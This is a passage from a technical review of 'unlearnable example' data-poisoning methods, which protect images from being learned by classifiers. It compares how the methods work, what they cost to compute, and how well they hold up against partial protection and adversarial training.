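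A measurement by Liu and colleagues supports this account of the early epochs. While training a network on noisy images, they compared the parameter gradients that clean and noisy versions of the images would produce. A cosine similarity of 1 means both versions would change the network in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are unrelated. In the second epoch, the similarity was 1.000 for AR and 0.999 for TAP, so the network was still learning from the content of the images. It was already near zero for EM and −0.090 for LSP, so the network had evidently learned the noise from these two generators at once. By the tenth epoch, the similarity was close to zero for all eight generators.

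The retraining scores also depend on the network. With VGG-16, AR scored only 1.29 points above an untrained network, compared with almost 23 points with ResNet-18. TAP's advantage was more than 20 points on all four networks tested.

Retraining the last layer is useful for measuring features, but it is not a good strategy for the trainer. Yu and colleagues trained a whole ResNet-18 on the same number of clean images (5,000, or 10% of CIFAR-10), and it reached 82.6% accuracy, more than any network in the table. The data owner's concern is privacy, since a model with poor accuracy may still contain usable information from the protected photographs.

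### PIL: a surrogate with a single layer

If a surrogate is useful because of the features it learns, a very weak surrogate should make weak noise. Liu and colleagues' generator, perturbation-induced linearization (PIL, January 2026), is a good test of this. Its surrogate is a single linear layer with no constant term, which multiplies an image's 3,072 colour values by a table of weights $w$ to get ten class scores and reaches only about 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

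Let $p(v)$ be the class probabilities that the surrogate gives for an input $v$, and let $u$ be the uniform distribution, which gives each class the same probability. For an image $x$ with label $y$, PIL looks for noise $\delta$ that minimises

$$L(\delta)=\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(\delta),\,y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x-\delta)\,\|\,u\big).$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, applied to the noise alone. It is low when the surrogate can read the label from $\delta$, which makes the noise a shortcut. The second term measures how far the surrogate's prediction for $x-\delta$ is from a uniform guess. It is low when the surrogate can no longer recognise the image, and Liu and colleagues call this semantic obfuscation. They set $\lambda$ to 0.9, so the shortcut term has most of the weight. The procedure is:

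```
start with an untrained linear classifier and random noise
repeat 30 times
    update the classifier on the clean images
repeat 30 times
    for every image:
        take one PGD step that lowers L
        clip the noise to 8/255
publish each image minus its noise
```

The subtraction in the last line makes PIL more like TAP than like EM. In the earlier hand example, the noise that the linear surrogate classifies as "cat" is $\tfrac{8}{255}\times(+1,-1,+1)$. Subtracting it lowers the cat's score from 0.60 to 0.49, exactly as TAP's loss-raising noise did. The second term pushes the score in the same direction, because a score of zero is a pure guess. A new classifier that relies on the noise then learns to associate "cat" with the absence of the cat pattern.

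PIL reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.11% to 12.77%. Four other networks had accuracies between 14.05% and 20.32%, and ResNet-18 had 2.26% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. A surrogate that recognises fewer than half of the images can thus make noise as harmful as a deep network's.

Two further experiments suggest that what the surrogate has learned about the images matters little. ResNet-18 still reached 90.71% accuracy when the noise was made with only the obfuscation term, the part that acts on the image's content, but only 13.12% with the shortcut term alone. Liu and colleagues also tried an untrained surrogate with random weights. Its noise still worked, but was weaker. When the trainer randomly rotated the images, accuracy was 27.99%, compared with 18.15% for noise from a trained surrogate. An untrained linear surrogate has learned nothing from the photographs, so its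 shortcut depends on them hardly more than LSP's does.

### Swapping the noise between images

Liu and colleagues also tested directly whether trained networks classify by the noise or by the image. They added the noise from one training image to another image chosen at random, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the label of the image the noise came from. A network that relied only on the noise would score 100%.

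ResNet-18 scored 99.52% with AR, 96.60% with PIL, 94.10% with LSP and 88.96% with NTGA. Liu and colleagues also list EM among the high-scoring methods. The results were nearly the same when they added the noise to unseen test images. For these generators, with or without a surrogate, the network has learned a link between noise and label that barely depends on the underlying photograph.

REM is the exception, with 17.71%. Linear models can fit its noise almost perfectly, yet the trained network does not recognise it on a different image. The network also classifies only 20.02% of the clean training images correctly, so it may have learned to respond to particular combinations of image and noise. If so, REM's noise is tied to the content of the image in a way that LSP's and AR's are not, which would support Fang and colleagues' premise in the case of one robust surrogate. It would also mean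 that noise can contain a linearly readable signal that the network does not use.

### Do networks become more linear?

Liu and colleagues propose that unlearnable noise in general works by making deep networks behave more like linear models, which are too simple to learn complex image content. They estimate linearity from the drop in accuracy under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that changes every colour value by the full allowed amount in one step, following the sign of the loss gradient. In a linear model, these signs are the same at every step, so one step finds the most harmful change. In a strongly curved model, the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to how the loss changes further away. A large drop in accuracy therefore suggests linear behaviour.

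They trained one network on CIFAR-10 with noise on half of the images and another on clean images only. At a step of 1/255, the network trained on noisy data always lost more than the clean one. The extra loss was 25.15 points for AR and 14.26 for LSP. Both are within the range of the model-based generators, from 9.60 for SEP to 25.44 for TAP. PIL, the only method designed to have this effect, was in the middle at 16.40.

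Accuracy under FGSM is a seriously limited proxy for linearity, because a model can lose accuracy by being more sensitive to small input changes without being any more linear. Liu and colleagues' measurements fit that explanation. After training on PIL images, the network's output responded more strongly to changes in almost every direction of the input, and the weakest response more than doubled.

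Networks trained with noise on half of the images also still classified close to 90% of clean test images correctly, so they became more vulnerable without the failure on clean images that this vulnerability is supposed to explain. The pattern is less regular when fewer images have noise. With LSP on 20% of the images, the network lost 28.12 points of accuracy under FGSM, less than the 31.19 points lost by the network trained only on clean data.

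Zhu and colleagues base a further objection on linear classifiers they trained on images with EM noise. These classifiers reached 32.09% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 39.13% after training on clean data. A deep network that only became linear should therefore keep an accuracy of about 30%, but many generators push deep networks well below that. Linearity could be part of the explanation only if the network also learned the wrong linear rule.

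### The mutual-information account

Zhu and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how much a network's features for a noisy image reveal about its features for the clean original. Mutual information measures this. For the clean features $Z$ and the noisy features $Z'$,

$$I(Z,Z')=H(Z')-H(Z'\mid Z),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is high if knowing $Z$ removes most of the uncertainty about $Z'$, and zero if the two are unrelated. On this account, noise works by making a network treat the clean and noisy versions of an image as nearly unrelated, so that what it learns from one does not apply to the other.

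Mutual information is hard to estimate for features with hundreds of dimensions, so Zhu and colleagues project the features onto 2,000 pairs of random directions, estimate the one-dimensional mutual information for each pair, and average the results. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the estimate was 0.7122 for clean data and 0.6747 for data with harmless random noise. The table shows how far each generator lowered the estimate from the clean value.

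| Generator | Kind | Drop in mutual information | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | model-based | 0.0722 | 24.17 |
| REM | model-based | 0.0832 | 22.94 |
| NTGA | model-based | 0.0996 | 23.11 |
| TAP | model-based | 0.1251 | 11.21 |
| SEM | model-based | 0.1375 | 14.78 |
| AR | pixel-level | 0.1500 | 17.41 |

AR, the only pixel-level generator measured, has the largest drop in the table, so the account gives no reason to expect weaker protection from pixel-level noise. The two kinds also had similar drops under adversarial training with a radius of 8/255, 0.0663 for AR and 0.0731 for EM, not much more than the 0.0524 for random noise.

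Zhu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.78 between the drop in mutual information and the loss of accuracy, where 1 would mean that both put the methods in the same order. The correlation for linear separability of the noise is only 0.03. Two easy cases raise the first figure. One is random noise, which does almost nothing, and the other is MI-UE, their own generator, which they designed to lower mutual information. Without these two, the correlation is 0.57, which is still better than linear separability, but the eight remaining generators are too few for a conclusive result.

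The results for different target models support the account more clearly. EM lowered a linear model's accuracy by 7 points and ResNet-18's by 70, and mutual information fell about twice as much in ResNet-18. A deep network can amplify a small change to the image from layer to layer, while a linear model works directly on the pixels, so the same change can only alter its input slightly.

The theory behind the account is weaker than these measurements. Under several assumptions, including that features in each class follow a normal distribution, Zhu and colleagues derive the bound

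$$R_{\text{clean}}\;\le\;R_{\text{noisy}}-4\,I(Z,Z')+4H(Y)+\tfrac12 d(Z,Z').$$

Here $R$ is the error rate on clean or noisy images, $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the labels, and $d$ is a distance between the two sets of features. Lower mutual information raises the right-hand side, which allows a higher error on clean images but does not guarantee it.

A second theorem leads to a practical method. If all noisy images of a class have almost the same features, those features can contain little information about which clean image they came from. MI-UE therefore trains a surrogate as EM does, but shapes the noise to draw the features of a class together and keep the classes apart. It lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.95%, and to 10.49% with half the usual noise budget. This reasoning doesn't require the noise to resemble features of the clean data.

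### The Bayes-error approach

Shortcut noise makes the training images easier to classify. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, try to make them harder. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given source of data:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\max_c\,p(c\mid x)\Big],$$

where $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that an image like $x$ belongs to class $c$. It is zero if every image can have only one label, and it grows as the classes overlap.

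To estimate it, Zhang and colleagues compare each image with all the others in the feature space of a ResNet-18. They give each neighbour's label a weight that shrinks with distance, and take the leading class's share of the total weight as the highest class probability. They then adjust the images by gradient steps within 8/255 to raise the estimate, which moves images towards other classes. On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453, and a ResNet-18 trained on the result reached 28.12% accuracy on clean test images.

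Zhang and colleagues prove that their steps never lower the estimated Bayes error, but the estimate depends on one network's features, so the guarantee in the title is narrower than it sounds. People can still recognise the altered photographs, so a classifier as good as a person would make few errors, and the true Bayes error cannot have risen to anywhere near 25%. The estimate does not explain the damage either, because a Bayes error of 25% would still allow 75% accuracy.

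The noise does behave differently when the trainer also has clean images. A network trained on a clean half of CIFAR-10 reached 91.16%. Adding the other half with EM noise raised this slightly, to 92.51%, but adding it with Zhang and colleagues' noise lowered it to 69.68%. Liu and colleagues' analysis of gradients suggests why EM does no harm here. If a share $\alpha$ of the images has noise and their gradient is at right angles to that of the clean images, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on the clean images, $L_c$, by

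$$-\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla_\theta L_c\|^2 .$$

The network then keeps learning from the clean images, but more slowly, as if the noisy ones were absent. Images that a network confuses with another class can instead counteract what it learns from the clean ones.

Zhang and colleagues did not test pixel-level noise, but by their measure, LSP should make data more learnable. It gives each class its own signal, which separates the classes further and lowers the Bayes error of the training data. EM does the same with a surrogate. Yet in their original tests, LSP and EM both reduced accuracy on clean images more than Zhang and colleagues' noise did. LSP and AR cannot make classes overlap, as Zhang and colleagues and EntF try to do, because that requires knowing where the classes lie in a network's feature space.

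## What each kind of generator costs and requires

A data owner must spend time training a network to find where the classes lie in its feature space. LSP and CUDA skip this step, and published timings support Fang and colleagues' praise for their efficiency, but the timings do not support the same praise for pixel-level generators as a group.

### Three sets of timings

Three papers list generation times for CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues used one Tesla V100 graphics card (GPU), except for LSP, which they ran on a single processor core. Sadasivan and colleagues used a V100 and ten processor cores, and Liu and colleagues used a newer RTX A6000. The table gives all times in seconds.

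| Generator | Kind | Yu and colleagues | Sadasivan and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSP | pixel-level | under 3 | – | 2.5 |
| CUDA | pixel-level | – | 10.8 | 9.1 (clipped) |
| PIL | linear surrogate | – | – | 40.5 |
| EM | deep surrogate | 3,500 | 1,440 | 1,650 |
| AR | pixel-level | – | – | 15,230 |
| NTGA | kernel surrogate | – | 18,720 | – |
| SEP | deep surrogate | – | – | 26,780 |
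| TAP | deep surrogate | 4,100 | 1,800 | 40,140 |
| REM | robust deep surrogate | – | 81,360 | 54,460 |

LSP and CUDA take seconds in every test. EM, the fastest generator with a deep surrogate, takes 130 to 180 times as long as CUDA, and REM takes 6,000 to 7,500 times as long. DeepConfuse is slower still. According to Fowl and colleagues, it takes five to seven days on a GPU, even for simple datasets.

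AR is an exception to this pattern because it trains no network, yet it took more than nine times as long as EM. Arithmetic can account for little of that time. For each CIFAR-10 image, AR computes 34 × 34 values in each of three colour layers, with eight multiplications per value. The whole training set therefore needs about 1.4 billion multiplications, which a single processor core can do in seconds.

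Liu and colleagues do not explain what took four hours. Their code may have been slow, because each value depends on earlier ones and a simple program computes them one at a time. The four hours may also include the search for the class rules. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed about 11 hours on one processor to find rules for ten classes, and about 4 hours on a GPU for 100 classes, with a looser test of how distinct the rules had to be. An owner needs to run this search only once, since the same rules work on other datasets. Using the published rules would avoid the search, but a trainer who knew them could build the matching filters and look for the noise.

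PIL trains a surrogate, but it was about 40 times faster than EM and only four to five times slower than clipped CUDA. Long generation times therefore come from running a deep network many times for every image, not from using a surrogate in itself.

### Counting the operations

Yu and colleagues compare the two kinds of generator with formulas for how the cost grows, ignoring constant factors:

$$\text{LSP: } O\!\left(\frac{nd}{p^2}\right),\qquad \text{deep surrogates: } O\big(nTL(dw+w^2)\big).$$

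Here $n$ is the number of images, $d$ the number of colour values in each, and $p$ the side length of a patch. The surrogate has $L$ layers of width $w$, and $T$ is the number of iterations used to make the noise.

The LSP formula includes one random number per patch, or roughly $d/p^2$ per image. It omits multiplying each pattern by the class's random matrix, which takes $m^2$ multiplications for a pattern with $m$ coordinates. It also omits writing out all $d$ values of the finished noise. A fuller count that includes both steps is $n(m^2+d)$.

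The surrogate's first layer connects $d$ inputs to $w$ units, which takes $dw$ multiplications, and each later layer takes $w^2$. One run through the network therefore takes $dw+(L-1)w^2$ multiplications. Yu and colleagues' formula counts the first layer's $dw$ multiplications $L$ times, so it overstates the total but is still valid as an upper limit.

Take CIFAR-10 with LSP's 25 coordinates, and compare it with a fully connected surrogate that has 18 layers of width 512 and takes TAP's 250 steps. Counting only forward runs, the corrected formulas give

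$$50{,}000\times(25^2+3{,}072)\approx 1.8\times10^{8}$$

for LSP and

$$50{,}000\times250\times(3{,}072\times512+17\times512^2)\approx 7.5\times10^{13}$$

for the surrogate, about 400,000 times as many. The measured gap between LSP and TAP was much smaller, at somewhat more than 1,300 times, partly because a GPU does many multiplications at once.

PIL is fast mainly because its linear surrogate is small, though it also needs fewer runs. One run of the surrogate takes only 30,720 multiplications. PIL needs about 90 runs per image: 30 to train the surrogate and 60 to make the noise, because its loss uses the surrogate twice at each step. The total over all images is $1.4\times10^{11}$ multiplications, about 550 times fewer than in the example with 18 layers.

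### REM and the saving from SEM

For each update of the surrogate, REM's nested searches require about 561 forward-backward passes through the network for every image in the batch, 550 for the noise and 11 for the surrogate. SEM's random changes reduce the total to 61.

By this count, SEM should be nine times faster than REM, but Liu, Xu and colleagues measured a factor of 3.9 on CIFAR-10, where REM took 22.6 hours and SEM took 5.78. Their timings for other variants do not match the count either. Skipping the adversarial search only when updating the surrogate removes 10 of the 561 runs, yet the time fell from 22 hours to 15. Evidently, either the run counts omit some of the work or the timings are rough.

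SEM is still slower than ordinary surrogates. It takes 5.78 hours, about 14 times as long as Sadasivan and colleagues list for EM, although the two papers used different GPUs.

### Why TAP's timings disagree

TAP took Liu and colleagues 22 times as long as it took Sadasivan and colleagues. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report using still more compute, roughly 6 hours on four GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. Hardware cannot explain the gap within the table, because the slowest run there used the newest card. The number of steps is not an obvious cause either, because the original method takes 250 and both Liu and colleagues and Sadasivan and colleagues report using the official code for the generators they compared.

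At 250 steps for each of 50,000 images, TAP needs 12.5 million runs through the network, not counting the training of its surrogate. REM needs about 390 million, or 31 times as many. That ratio is reasonably close to the one in Sadasivan and colleagues' table, where REM took 45 times as long as TAP. In Liu and colleagues' table, REM took only 1.4 times as long, so their TAP run must have done much more work per step than this count assumes, or used the GPU much less efficiently.

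Fowl and colleagues also transform the images at random while making the noise and compute the gradient through the transformation. This adds some work, but probably far less than a twentyfold increase. Unreported settings, such as the batch size or the number of restarts, could explain the rest of the difference, but the cause is unknown because none of the papers breaks the time down. TAP may take about as long as EM or more than 20 times as long, depending on which test is right.

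### Larger images

On ImageNet-100, Sadasivan and colleagues list generation times of 0.15 hours for CUDA, 3.9 for EM, 5.2 for TAP, 14.6 for NTGA and 51.2 for REM. CUDA is still the fastest, but its lead over EM shrinks from a factor of 133 to 26, partly because it uses larger filters on these images.

Lighter settings can also reduce the times for surrogate methods. Liu, Xu and colleagues ran TAP for 100 steps on ImageNet instead of 250, and computed NTGA on blocks of 100 images instead of 4,000. Smaller NTGA blocks take less computation, but they made the noise much weaker in Yuan and Wu's CIFAR-10 tests.

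Yu and colleagues measured the time needed to generate the noise for their ImageNet subset as more than 28,000 seconds for EM, more than 30,000 seconds for TAP, and again less than 3 seconds for LSP. The LSP figure probably leaves out writing the noise at full size, since the subset's roughly 130,000 images contain about 20 billion colour values at 224 by 224 pixels.

REM's time on this dataset is uncertain. Liu, Xu and colleagues list 5.2 hours, a tenth of Sadasivan and colleagues' figure and less than a quarter of their own figure for CIFAR-10. They used two GPUs for ImageNet, but that could at best halve the time, so it cannot fully explain either gap. They list 1.33 hours for SEM, which is the same relative saving over REM as on CIFAR-10. That relative saving would hold even if a misplaced decimal point affected both numbers.

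### What the owner needs besides time

All these generators need the label of every image. In face recognition, the label is the person's identity, which is easy to supply. Labeling is harder for someone who posts holiday photographs, because they cannot know which classes a trainer will use.

The generators differ more in whether the owner needs all the images at once. Fowl and colleagues object that EM needs them all at once because it updates the surrogate and the noise together, whereas a social media company receives its images over time. TAP avoids this by keeping its surrogate fixed, so the owner can process each new image separately. LSP, AR and CUDA can also handle later uploads, provided the owner keeps the settings for each class. Handling sequential data thus depends on a fixed recipe or surrogate, which a model-based generator can also have. Even EM can handle new images in its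 class-wise form, where the owner adds the class's existing pattern to each one.

Surrogate methods usually train a network from scratch for every new dataset. Sadasivan and colleagues say they must, but an owner can sometimes use an existing network. To protect 50 people in the WebFace collection, Fowl and colleagues used a face-recognition model that other researchers had already trained on WebFace. Huang and colleagues had no such model and made EM noise with the help of photographs of 100 people from another collection, CelebA.

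The trained recogniser identified the protected people in 86% of their test photographs without noise, 16% with EM and 8% with TAP. LSP, which needed neither a borrowed network nor extra photographs, reduced this to 13.6%, slightly better than EM. TAP's extra resources therefore gave stronger protection than LSP here, but EM's did not.

For CUDA, Sadasivan and colleagues make the unusual assumption that the publisher deletes the clean originals, because a trainer with some originals and their filtered versions could work out the filters. Few photographers would accept that, but keeping the originals offline would serve the same purpose as long as nobody leaked them.

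### Protecting only part of the data

Neither kind of generator lowers accuracy much if the trainer also has clean images of the same classes. When Liu and colleagues altered 80% of CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images still ranged from 79.80% with REM to 85.70% with SEP.

Showing that the network learned from the protected images requires comparing these accuracies with those of a network trained on the clean fifth alone. Four papers made this comparison with standard training, and the table gives their accuracies in percent.

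| Paper | Clean fifth alone | With pixel-level noise on the rest | With surrogate-model noise on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 78.96 to 81.30 | LSP 81.62, AR 84.96 | EM 82.15, TAP 83.92, REM 79.80 |
| Sadasivan and colleagues | 84.30 | CUDA 85.61 | – |
| Yu and colleagues | 86.5 | LSP 86.3 | EM 86.8, TAP 88.2 |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | 87.90 | AR 83.28 | EM 84.56, TAP 84.70 |

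Adding the protected images changes the result by only a few points in either direction, much less than adding clean images would. The two kinds of noise work about equally well. This nearly meets Liu and colleagues' standard for success on partly protected data. In their tests with PIL, adding 45,000 protected images to 5,000 clean ones helped less than adding another 5,000 clean ones.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues go further and conclude that a trainer would do better to discard AR images. When only 5% of the data was clean, adding the AR images lowered accuracy from 74.97% to 62.69%, although the second figure varied considerably over four runs. This conclusion calls for caution because the table shows that accuracy with the same number of clean images and no noise differs by almost nine points between papers, presumably because each group trained its network differently. Adding AR images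 appears to lower accuracy where the clean-only network did well and raise it where that network did badly.

Protection works much better if the owner alters every image of some classes and leaves the other classes alone. When Yu and colleagues put LSP noise on all the images of one CIFAR-10 class, the network correctly classified 2.7% of that class's test images and 94.7% of those from the other nine classes. With EM noise, the figures were 2.4% and 94.6%. The pattern also held with five protected classes. For someone who wants to avoid face recognition, this means other people's unprotected photographs do little harm, but clean photographs of that person already online could undo much of the protection.

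Adversarial training also weakens partial protection with generators besides REM and the min-max-min method. At a radius of 4/255, adding the protected images to the clean fifth of the data raised accuracy from 79.41% to 84.34% with CUDA in Sadasivan and colleagues' test. In Liu, Xu and colleagues' test, it rose to 85.19% with SEM, 88.09% with REM, 89.02% with LSP and 89.10% with EM. A fully clean dataset gave 89.51%, so the network learned almost as much from images with LSP or EM noise as from clean ones.

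## Does adversarial training defeat pixel-level noise in particular?

The claim of Fang and colleagues amounts to a short argument:

1. Pixel-level noise has no significant relation to the features of the clean data.
2. Adversarial training makes a model rely on robust features.
3. Pixel-level noise must therefore fail against adversarial training.

Step 1 holds for LSP and AR but is doubtful for OPS and CUDA, whose recipes use the images.

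Step 3 does not follow even if both premises are true. The definition of a robust feature does not require it to belong to the original image. In a noisy training set, the noise predicts the label, so if it is strong enough to survive the trainer's search, it is a robust feature of that set. The argument therefore also needs the premise that noise unrelated to the data's features is fragile.

Fang and colleagues did not test that premise, so the evidence has to come from other groups. Their main comparisons leave out every pixel-level generator, and so do the remaining tables of the 2023 paper, which vary the surrogate and the target model. In the supplement to their later paper, they vary the random seed and compare two versions of REM, but again include no pixel-level generator.

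### Why adversarial training should work against any small noise

Tao and colleagues turned the observation that the clean image lies within the trainer's search into a theorem about whole datasets. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the source of the clean data and $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}$ its noisy version, and suppose that the owner moved no image by more than $\epsilon$ and changed no label. Then, for any classifier $f$,

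$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal{D})\;\le\;\mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f,\widehat{\mathcal{D}}).$$

The left side is the average loss on clean images. The right side is the average loss on noisy images after the trainer has made the worst change of size up to $\epsilon$ to each one. Adversarial training lowers the right side, which is an upper bound on the left side.

The theorem depends only on the size of the noise, so it gives no reason to expect pixel-level noise to do worse than surrogate noise. If the trainer's radius is larger than the noise budget, the ceiling still holds but may be too high to be useful. The theorem also concerns averages over the whole data distribution, but the trainer lowers the loss only on a finite training set. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the defence depends on the model generalising from that set.

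They explain the mechanism with a simplified model. Each data point has a label $y=\pm1$, one strong feature that averages $y$, and $d$ weak features that each average $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small. Every feature varies randomly around its average. The owner may shift each feature by $2\eta$, which is enough to either reverse or strengthen the weak features. Reversing them makes them average $-\eta y$, much as TAP's noise points to a wrong class. Strengthening them makes them average $3\eta y$, much as EM's noise makes the label easier to predict.

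The table gives the accuracy on clean data, in percent, of the best classifier of each kind when $\eta=0.01$, the scatter has a standard deviation of 1, and there are 10,000 weak features. The adversarial radius is 0.02, the same as the owner's budget.

| Training data | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak features reversed | 50.0 | 84.1 |
| Weak features strengthened | 89.7 | 92.1 |

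The best possible accuracy is 92.1%. Adversarial training uses only the strong feature against reversed features. Against strengthened features, it keeps the weak features but gives them less weight, which happens to restore the ideal balance.

Both attacks alter features that already predict the label in clean data, so neither is pixel-level noise in Fang and colleagues' sense. The model can be extended to noise unrelated to the data by replacing the weak features with 10,000 that average zero on clean data and letting the owner shift each by $0.03y$. A classifier trained on clean data would use only the strong feature and reach 84.1% accuracy. After standard training on the noisy data, accuracy on clean data is 62.4%. Adversarial training raises it to 67.1% at a radius of 0.01 and 75.8% at 0.02, and recovers 84.1% only at 0.03, when the radius equals the shift.

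So unrelated noise has no special weakness in this model. It loses its effect gradually as the radius approaches the size of the noise. But deep networks are not linear classifiers, so the missing premise could still be true of them.

### Comparisons at equal size

Tao and colleagues tested one pixel-level recipe, which adds the same random pattern to every image of a class. They compared it with noise from ordinary surrogates and from DeepConfuse, limiting every change to 8/255. With standard training on CIFAR-10, the random patterns lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 10.12%. With adversarial training at a radius of 8/255, accuracy was 84.57% with the random patterns, between 82.84% and 86.74% with the five model-based methods, and 85.18% on clean data. Both kinds of noise lose nearly all their effect once the radius matches the budget, as the theorem would suggest.

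The random patterns did fail at smaller radii than the surrogate noise. In a separate test, Tao and colleagues limited the noise to a length of 0.5 and varied the radius, also measured as a length. A radius of about 0.1 removed much of the random patterns' effect. The best radius was about 0.25 for surrogate noise that differs from image to image, and about 0.4 for surrogate noise shared by a class. The random patterns were also the only noise that weakened much when the trainer added random changes to the images instead of searching for the worst ones. Accuracy rose from 10.12% to 27.56% for the random patterns, and by about two points or less for the other five methods.

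This is the best evidence for Fang and colleagues' claim, but it concerns a cruder recipe than any they discuss. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tested noise with more structure. They scaled every kind of noise to a length of 1, so differences in size cannot explain the results, and trained three networks for each setting. "Blocks" are patches of random colour shared by all images of a class, similar to LSP but simpler. TAP here is the untargeted version. The table shows percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, with the adversarial radius measured as a length.

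| Noise | Kind | Radius 0.125 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | – | 87.07 | 84.75 | 81.19 | 77.01 |
| AR | pixel-level | 33.22 | 57.08 | 81.27 | 79.07 |
| 16 blocks | pixel-level | 47.99 | 71.43 | 80.47 | 76.65 |
| 4 blocks | pixel-level | 75.05 | 81.23 | 79.71 | 76.47 |
| Random pixels | pixel-level | 86.31 | 84.17 | 80.11 | 76.26 |
| TAP | model-based | 33.30 | 72.27 | 81.15 | 78.73 |
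| EM | model-based | 70.66 | 84.80 | 83.04 | 79.11 |

Pixel-level noise includes both the most effective poison against adversarial training and one of the least effective. At a radius of 0.25, AR lowers accuracy by almost 28 points compared with clean data, more than twice as much as TAP. The difference of about 15 points is far larger than the variation between runs. EM has no effect, and random pixels have almost none.

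The low score of random pixels agrees with Tao and colleagues' result. The 16 blocks show that structure can make pixel-level noise much more durable, even without any information about the images. Convolutional networks probably cannot match an exact pattern pixel by pixel when the trainer also crops the images at random, so the signal from random pixels is weak to begin with. At a radius of 0.5, half the length of the noise, every kind of noise is within 1.5 points of clean data or above it, so a trainer does not need to cancel the noise completely.

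### LSP and AR against surrogate noise

Liu and colleagues tested the published generators against adversarial training at four radii, this time with the more common limit on the change per colour value. The trainer's search took seven steps. The LSP and AR noise had a length of 1, while the surrogate methods could change every value by up to 8/255. The table shows ResNet-18's percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

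| Noise | Kind | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | – | 88.31 | 86.41 | 80.59 | 60.15 |
| LSP | pixel-level | 69.65 | 84.70 | 79.79 | 59.65 |
| AR | pixel-level | 71.07 | 73.11 | 71.72 | 64.29 |
| PIL | linear surrogate | 78.15 | 83.36 | 79.25 | 58.23 |
| EM | ordinary surrogate | 87.04 | 85.91 | 80.21 | 62.53 |
| TAP | ordinary surrogate | 80.56 | 83.93 | 77.77 | 60.01 |
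| NTGA | kernel surrogate | 79.46 | 82.52 | 77.53 | 57.68 |
| SEP | ordinary surrogates | 80.63 | 74.34 | 72.17 | 63.22 |
| REM | robust surrogate | 29.01 | 42.84 | 82.67 | 62.88 |

At 2/255, LSP and AR protect the data better than every surrogate method except REM, despite a tighter overall noise budget, which is the opposite of what the claim implies. At 4/255, LSP loses almost all its effect, lowering accuracy by only 1.7 points relative to clean data. AR still lowers it by 13.3 points, slightly more than SEP and far less than REM.

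REM's advantage disappears at 8/255, which equals its noise budget. Accuracy is then about two points higher with REM than with clean data, and AR gives the lowest accuracy in the column. At 16/255, no method gives useful protection, since adversarial training has already reduced accuracy on clean data to 60.15%.

A trainer who has a few clean images for checking and can choose the best of the four radii reaches 87.04% with EM, 84.70% with LSP, 82.67% with REM and 73.11% with AR. By this measure, AR noise, which is made without images or a network, is the most durable in the table. But its advantage depends on how the trainer's changes are limited. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues limited the length of the changes to 0.5 instead of limiting each value, the network learned from AR images as well as from clean ones.

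Individual results at small radii also vary between papers. For EM at 2/255, Fang and colleagues report an accuracy about 16 points lower than Liu and colleagues do, although Fang's network was more accurate on clean data. The lower figure would make EM about as effective as LSP at this radius. EM fails at 4/255 in all these tests, so the papers disagree only about how quickly it fails as the radius grows.

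### How much the size of the noise explains

LSP's sudden loss of effect has a simple explanation. If noise with a length of 1 has the same size everywhere in a CIFAR-10 image, each colour value changes by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3072}}\approx 0.018\approx\frac{4.6}{255}.$$

A search with radius 2/255 can reduce this to 2.6/255, or 57% of the noise. A search with radius 4/255 can reduce it to 0.6/255, or 13%. The accuracies fit these figures well, since LSP lowers accuracy by 18.7 points at the smaller radius and by 1.7 at the larger one.

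The calculation is only a rough guide because LSP's patches differ in strength. If the values instead followed a normal distribution with the same total length, about 38% of them would exceed 4/255, and the search could remove only about 55% of the length. But in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' tests, a search that could remove half the length restored accuracy, so by either calculation LSP should fail at around 4/255.

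It also suggests that LSP would last somewhat longer at its original length of 1.30, where the typical change is 6/255. A search with radius 4/255 would leave a third of that noise if it were evenly spread. The failure at 4/255 therefore reflects the chosen size as well as the recipe.

AR noise has the same length as LSP noise but keeps some of its effect at 4/255 and even at 8/255. This may be because AR noise has a few very large values, which the trainer can't cancel when it can change each value by at most 4/255. When only the total length of the change is limited, the trainer can concentrate the change on those few values, which would explain why AR does worse in that test.

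The rule linking AR's pixels does not easily explain why the noise holds up under adversarial training. The absolute weights of the filter that detects the rule add up to at least 2, so an adversarial search with radius 4/255 can shift the filter's response by at least 8/255, which is more than a typical value of the noise. A network that relied only on this filter should therefore be easy to mislead. Adversarially trained networks may use some other regularity in AR noise, perhaps one involving its largest values.

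#### Where size gives the wrong answer

In Liu and colleagues' test of adversarial training with a search radius of 2/255, EM noise lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, while LSP and AR lowered it by 18.7 and 17.2. By size alone, EM should have outlasted the other two, because it can change every value by up to 8/255 and a search with that radius would leave at least three quarters of any change at that limit.

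Fang and colleagues' results on other datasets are an even clearer exception. Adversarial training at a radius of 1/255, an eighth of the noise budget, brought a network trained on CIFAR-100 with EM noise to 71.47% accuracy, compared with 71.90% for clean data. On their ImageNet subset, the accuracies were 74.88% and 76.20%. The networks learned almost normally even though the trainer's search left most of the noise in place.

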